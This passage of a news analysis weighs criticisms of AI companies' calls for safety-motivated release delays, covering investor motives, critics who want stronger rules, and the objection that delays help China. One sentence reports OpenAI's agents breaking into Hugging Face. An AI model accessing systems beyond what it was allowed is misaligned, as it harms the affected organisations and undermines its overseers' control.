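Warnings can also serve as advertising, since calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the companies' calls for caution seemed meant to please investors before they sold shares to the public. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic described the same delay as a business risk before its listing and as leadership on safety afterwards. This is a good reason to discount what executives say about their motives, but the danger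 is real even if companies profit from talking about it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, says their proposals "dissipate and redirect" public pressure that could have produced stronger rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of future catastrophes distracts from present harms, including the military use of AI.

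Trump has called warnings about risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, instead accuses Amodei of wanting to hold China back with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei does want to restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop its developers from copying American models, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

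He puts that lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A single six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it if Chinese developers kept their pace, though those who train on American models' answers would also have less to learn from. A permanent rule would shorten the lead with each generation of American models. If a 90-day wait added 45 days to each generation, a six-month lead would be gone after four. The fear of helping China is therefore a weak objection to what Anthropic has done so far, but a serious one to a permanent rule that binds only American companies.
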